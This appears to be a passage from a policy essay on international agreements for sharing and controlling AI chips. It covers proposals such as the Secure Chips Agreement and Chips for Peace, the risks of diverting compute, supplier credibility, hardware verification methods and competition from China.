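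| Proposal | Would excluded states have a say? | What could they claim? | Would the leading states limit themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | As members, though suppliers could start without them | Large chip imports, if they meet the standard | Only the riskiest training |
| Chips for Peace | Yes, especially over benefits | A share of the benefits, in a form still to be agreed | Safety rules, with no cap on computing |
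| NPT+ | Not necessarily | Compensation, such as access to AI services | Norms on use |
| MIRI's agreement | Yes, if they join the negotiations | Evidence that others obey the limits | Yes, on training and some research |
| UN fund | Yes, through the UN | Nothing guaranteed; they could apply for help | No |

### Sharing chips without spreading the danger

The IAEA can equip a radiotherapy ward without bringing a country much closer to a bomb. Chips are harder to share safely, because a hospital's chips can also train the kind of model the controls are meant to restrict. O'Keefe warns that a state might collect its share of chips and model weights and then leave the agreement.

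How much this matters depends on the number of chips. According to Belfield, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and by 2024 governments were treating 10²⁶ as the point at which a model needed extra scrutiny. Suppose that a state left with 50,000 H100s, the Diffusion Rule's basic quota, and got 400 trillion useful operations a second from each. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it could perform:

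50,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations

That is more than eight times what GPT-4 took, though leading companies now train on considerably more. With 758 H100s, the number that triggers the November 2026 rule on data centres, the same state would need over ten years to reach 10²⁶. A few hundred donated chips therefore add little to the risk that a country will train a frontier model.

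Supplying an excluded state with a small number of chips adds more to the risk that it will run a dangerous model than to the risk that it will train one. As Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, running an AI system takes much less infrastructure than creating it, so even a small cluster could run many copies of a dangerous model that someone had stolen or published.

A state that left the agreement with chips would at least not keep its advantage for long. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, but chips go out of date so quickly that Belfield considers them hard to stockpile. A chip factory, however, can go on producing after its government has left, so cautious negotiators would share chips more readily than the machines that make them.

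### Chips, rented computing or finished services

Suppliers could also share AI without handing over chips, by renting out computing power cheaply or subsidising finished services such as a chatbot or a program that analyses X-rays.

| What the supplier shares | Benefit to the recipient | Can the supplier take it back? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Widest: it can train, adapt and run its own models and keep its data at home | Hardly, until the chips go out of date | The recipient resells them or leaves the agreement with them |
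| Rented computing | Nearly as wide, with no hardware to buy | Yes, quickly | Customers hide forbidden training; the supplier uses access as a threat |
| Finished AI services | Useful at once, even without specialists, but hard to adapt | Yes, quickly, for a single user if necessary | Users misuse a powerful model; the country stays dependent |

For a clinic in Accra, the finished service may well be the best of the three, but price is still an obstacle. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which Dennis and colleagues compare with average incomes of $1,145 a year or less in low-income countries. They suggest subsidies or lower prices for poorer users. Even a free service would not have reached most people in sub-Saharan Africa, where only 37 percent were online in 2023.

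American strategists like finished services for a different reason. CNAS (2025) recommends supporting useful AI applications abroad partly to reduce other countries' demand for frontier computing power of their own. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests giving allies monitored access to private frontier models in exchange for domestic steps to stop weaponised AI from spreading.

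Access to AI services compensates people who use AI, but much of the industry's resistance to chip controls comes from companies that want to sell it. If Malaysia's government got cheap access to an American model, a data-centre company in Johor would gain nothing and might lose customers. Emery-Xu and colleagues' first test of whether NPT+ can work at all is whether national economies depend on the same chips as advanced AI. If they do, Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a regime that restricts those chips to be difficult or impossible to construct.

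Some users also need more than a finished service. Dennis and colleagues note that developers built most leading models mainly for English speakers, so a company in Jakarta may need computing power to adapt one for Indonesian farmers. Renting that power is probably the best compromise, because the company gets the computing it needs and the supplier can still cut off a customer who starts training something forbidden. However, the supplier could also threaten a cutoff to press Indonesia's government on an unrelated matter, and Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the dangers of sharing AI's benefits.

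Cash would give recipients the most freedom, since they could spend it on chips, services or anything else. AI companies could pledge a share of any profits above a very high threshold before they know whether they will earn them. OpenAI started out with a similar measure, a cap on investors' returns, but by early 2025 it reportedly planned to drop the cap to attract investment.

### Would the supplier keep its promise?

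A government that gives something up now in exchange for chips later runs a similar risk. Suppose that meeting the terms costs Malaysia 6 points once, for inspectors and lost Chinese business, and that access to chips is worth 2 points a year. Each year there is a probability *q* that Washington ends the arrangement before that year's chips arrive. Malaysia can then expect to receive:

2(1 − *q*) + 2(1 − *q*)² + 2(1 − *q*)³ + … = 2(1 − *q*)/*q*

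This is more than 6 only if *q* is below 0.25. If Malaysian ministers think there is more than a one-in-four chance each year that Washington will back out, they should refuse the offer. The figures are invented, but the ministers have seen BIS abandon the Diffusion Rule's quotas and change its chip rules repeatedly since. Not all of those changes hurt buyers, but none required a buyer's agreement.

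A treaty would make the promise more believable. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that breaking a treaty damages a state politically, and that credible assurances matter as much as credible threats. But India had a signed agreement for its Tarapur fuel, and Congress changed the terms. Governments also lose interest in rewarding restraint once a danger seems to recede. After the Cold War, the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, partly because exporters wanted to sell. Emery-Xu and colleagues call it a paradox that a non-proliferation regime may need more upkeep as the threat shrinks.

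The supplier could make its promise most convincing by delivering the chips first, but that would also make it easiest for the recipient to take them and leave the agreement. Delivery in instalments would reduce the risk to both sides, because neither could lose more than one shipment at a time, and Malaysia would have a reason to keep its word for as long as it wanted the next generation of chips.

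Another way to bind the supplier is to stop it from deciding alone. O'Keefe suggests that states cooperating on chip controls may want procedures to check the "unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". For instance, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan might have to agree before anyone cut Malaysia off. Their votes would mean little if BIS could still block a Taiwanese chip through the foreign direct product rule, so the United States would have to give up using that rule against members in good standing. It would not have to give up any chips, but it would lose the freedom of action that BIS has used most.

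### What can inspectors check in 2026?

Members would also need to know whether others were complying. Ansari (2026) rates 20 methods of monitoring chips, verifying claims about them and enforcing limits in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Inspectors could visit data centres now and use electricity records to find large clusters, but the methods that a treaty would need most are the least developed.

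Location checks are among the more promising. A trusted server in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, and no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A reply from Shenzhen would therefore take at least:

2 × 2,500 ÷ 300 ≈ 17 milliseconds

A reply within 10 milliseconds would prove that the chip was no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and considers the software version achievable with ordinary engineering. This check would help BIS catch smuggling, but it would not reveal that a Shanghai company was renting the chip in Malaysia.

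Workload monitoring checks what the chips are doing. In cooperative data centres, software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, without reading anyone's data. But if 10 of 1,000 computing jobs were forbidden training runs, and the software classified 95 percent of both forbidden and permitted jobs correctly, it would catch nine or ten of the forbidden runs and also flag about 50 permitted jobs, so five out of six alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works against an operator who disguises the training, and its accuracy falls when a customer splits a job among several providers.

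The software also can't distinguish a hospital's training run from an army's, so the old difficulty of separating civilian from military use remains. This favours agreements that limit the amount of computing, such as MIRI's, over any that would let Malaysia use its chips for everything except weapons, because an inspector can check the amount without finding out what the model is for.

Even the amount of computation is hard to measure reliably. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but they are meant for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to build secure meters, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began at the end of 2026, the wait would end between 2032 and 2034. In the meantime, auditors might use a cruder test that Belfield mentions,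 in which they send puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answered late might be busy with undeclared work.

Chipmakers could also design chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their licence. This would make cheating much harder, but Ansari expects many states to object to whoever controls the renewals. It would also make the supplier's promise harder to trust, since Washington could shut down chips that Malaysia had already paid for.

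Ansari's standard is lower than perfect security. IAEA inspectors have to make the diversion of nuclear material difficult to hide, not impossible to carry out, and the same could be enough for chips.

### An offer from China

O'Keefe expects any American-led bargain to compete with Chinese technology that comes with fewer conditions. China has too few good chips to offer them widely today, but if it had enough, they could compete without being as good as Nvidia's. In the example above, Malaysia recovers its 6 points in three years if its only alternative is to have no chips. If Chinese chips with no conditions were worth 1.5 points a year, the American bargain would add only half a point a year, and Malaysia would need 12 years to break even.

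Suppliers could respond by offering more or asking for less, but either would make the bargain less useful to them. They could also bring China in. If China exported chips, it might come to dislike every customer having powerful AI, as Moscow came to dislike more states having nuclear weapons. O'Keefe sees some Chinese openness to preventing a catastrophe. Belfield lists reasons for doubt, including general hostility between the United States and China, Western fear of Chinese espionage and China's objections to the existing controls.

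In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. They infer that rivals won't see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. That is a serious problem for Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement, which both start from a group of American allies. Belfield replies that his agreement would at least give China a way to qualify for chips that the 2024 controls denied it. This reply has been weaker since January 2026, when BIS began considering H200 sales to China without asking for the commitments his agreement would require.

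### Is a bargain needed yet?

A sceptic could say that Washington has no need to offer anything in return for compliance it already gets. Export controls don't require the consent of the countries they affect, and the suppliers are in a strong position. Belfield reports that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Belfield expects this concentration to last, because companies built the supply chain over decades at a cost of trillions of dollars, and competitors have tried and failed to break into it. Markets may also spread much of AI's benefit without a treaty, as Dennis and colleagues acknowledge.

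Ansari is less confident that the concentration will last, and warns that suppliers have less and less time to use it to govern chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that American design software will remain indispensable. Better training methods could also make large clusters less important. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, so this is only an early sign.

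The sceptic is probably right about the next few years, at least about how companies will behave, but the argument is weak on timing. Secure meters would not become common until the early 2030s, and suppliers can insist on them only while buyers cannot get comparable chips elsewhere. If Washington waits until Chinese chips are competitive before it offers a bargain, it will have less to offer and no way to check that others keep to the terms.

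The United States could also offer some of the missing terms while conceding very little. It could publish a standard for export controls and customer checks, let outside inspectors judge whether Malaysia met it, and promise licences if it did. It would not have to give away chips or limit American companies, but BIS would have to accept that a country it still distrusted might pass.
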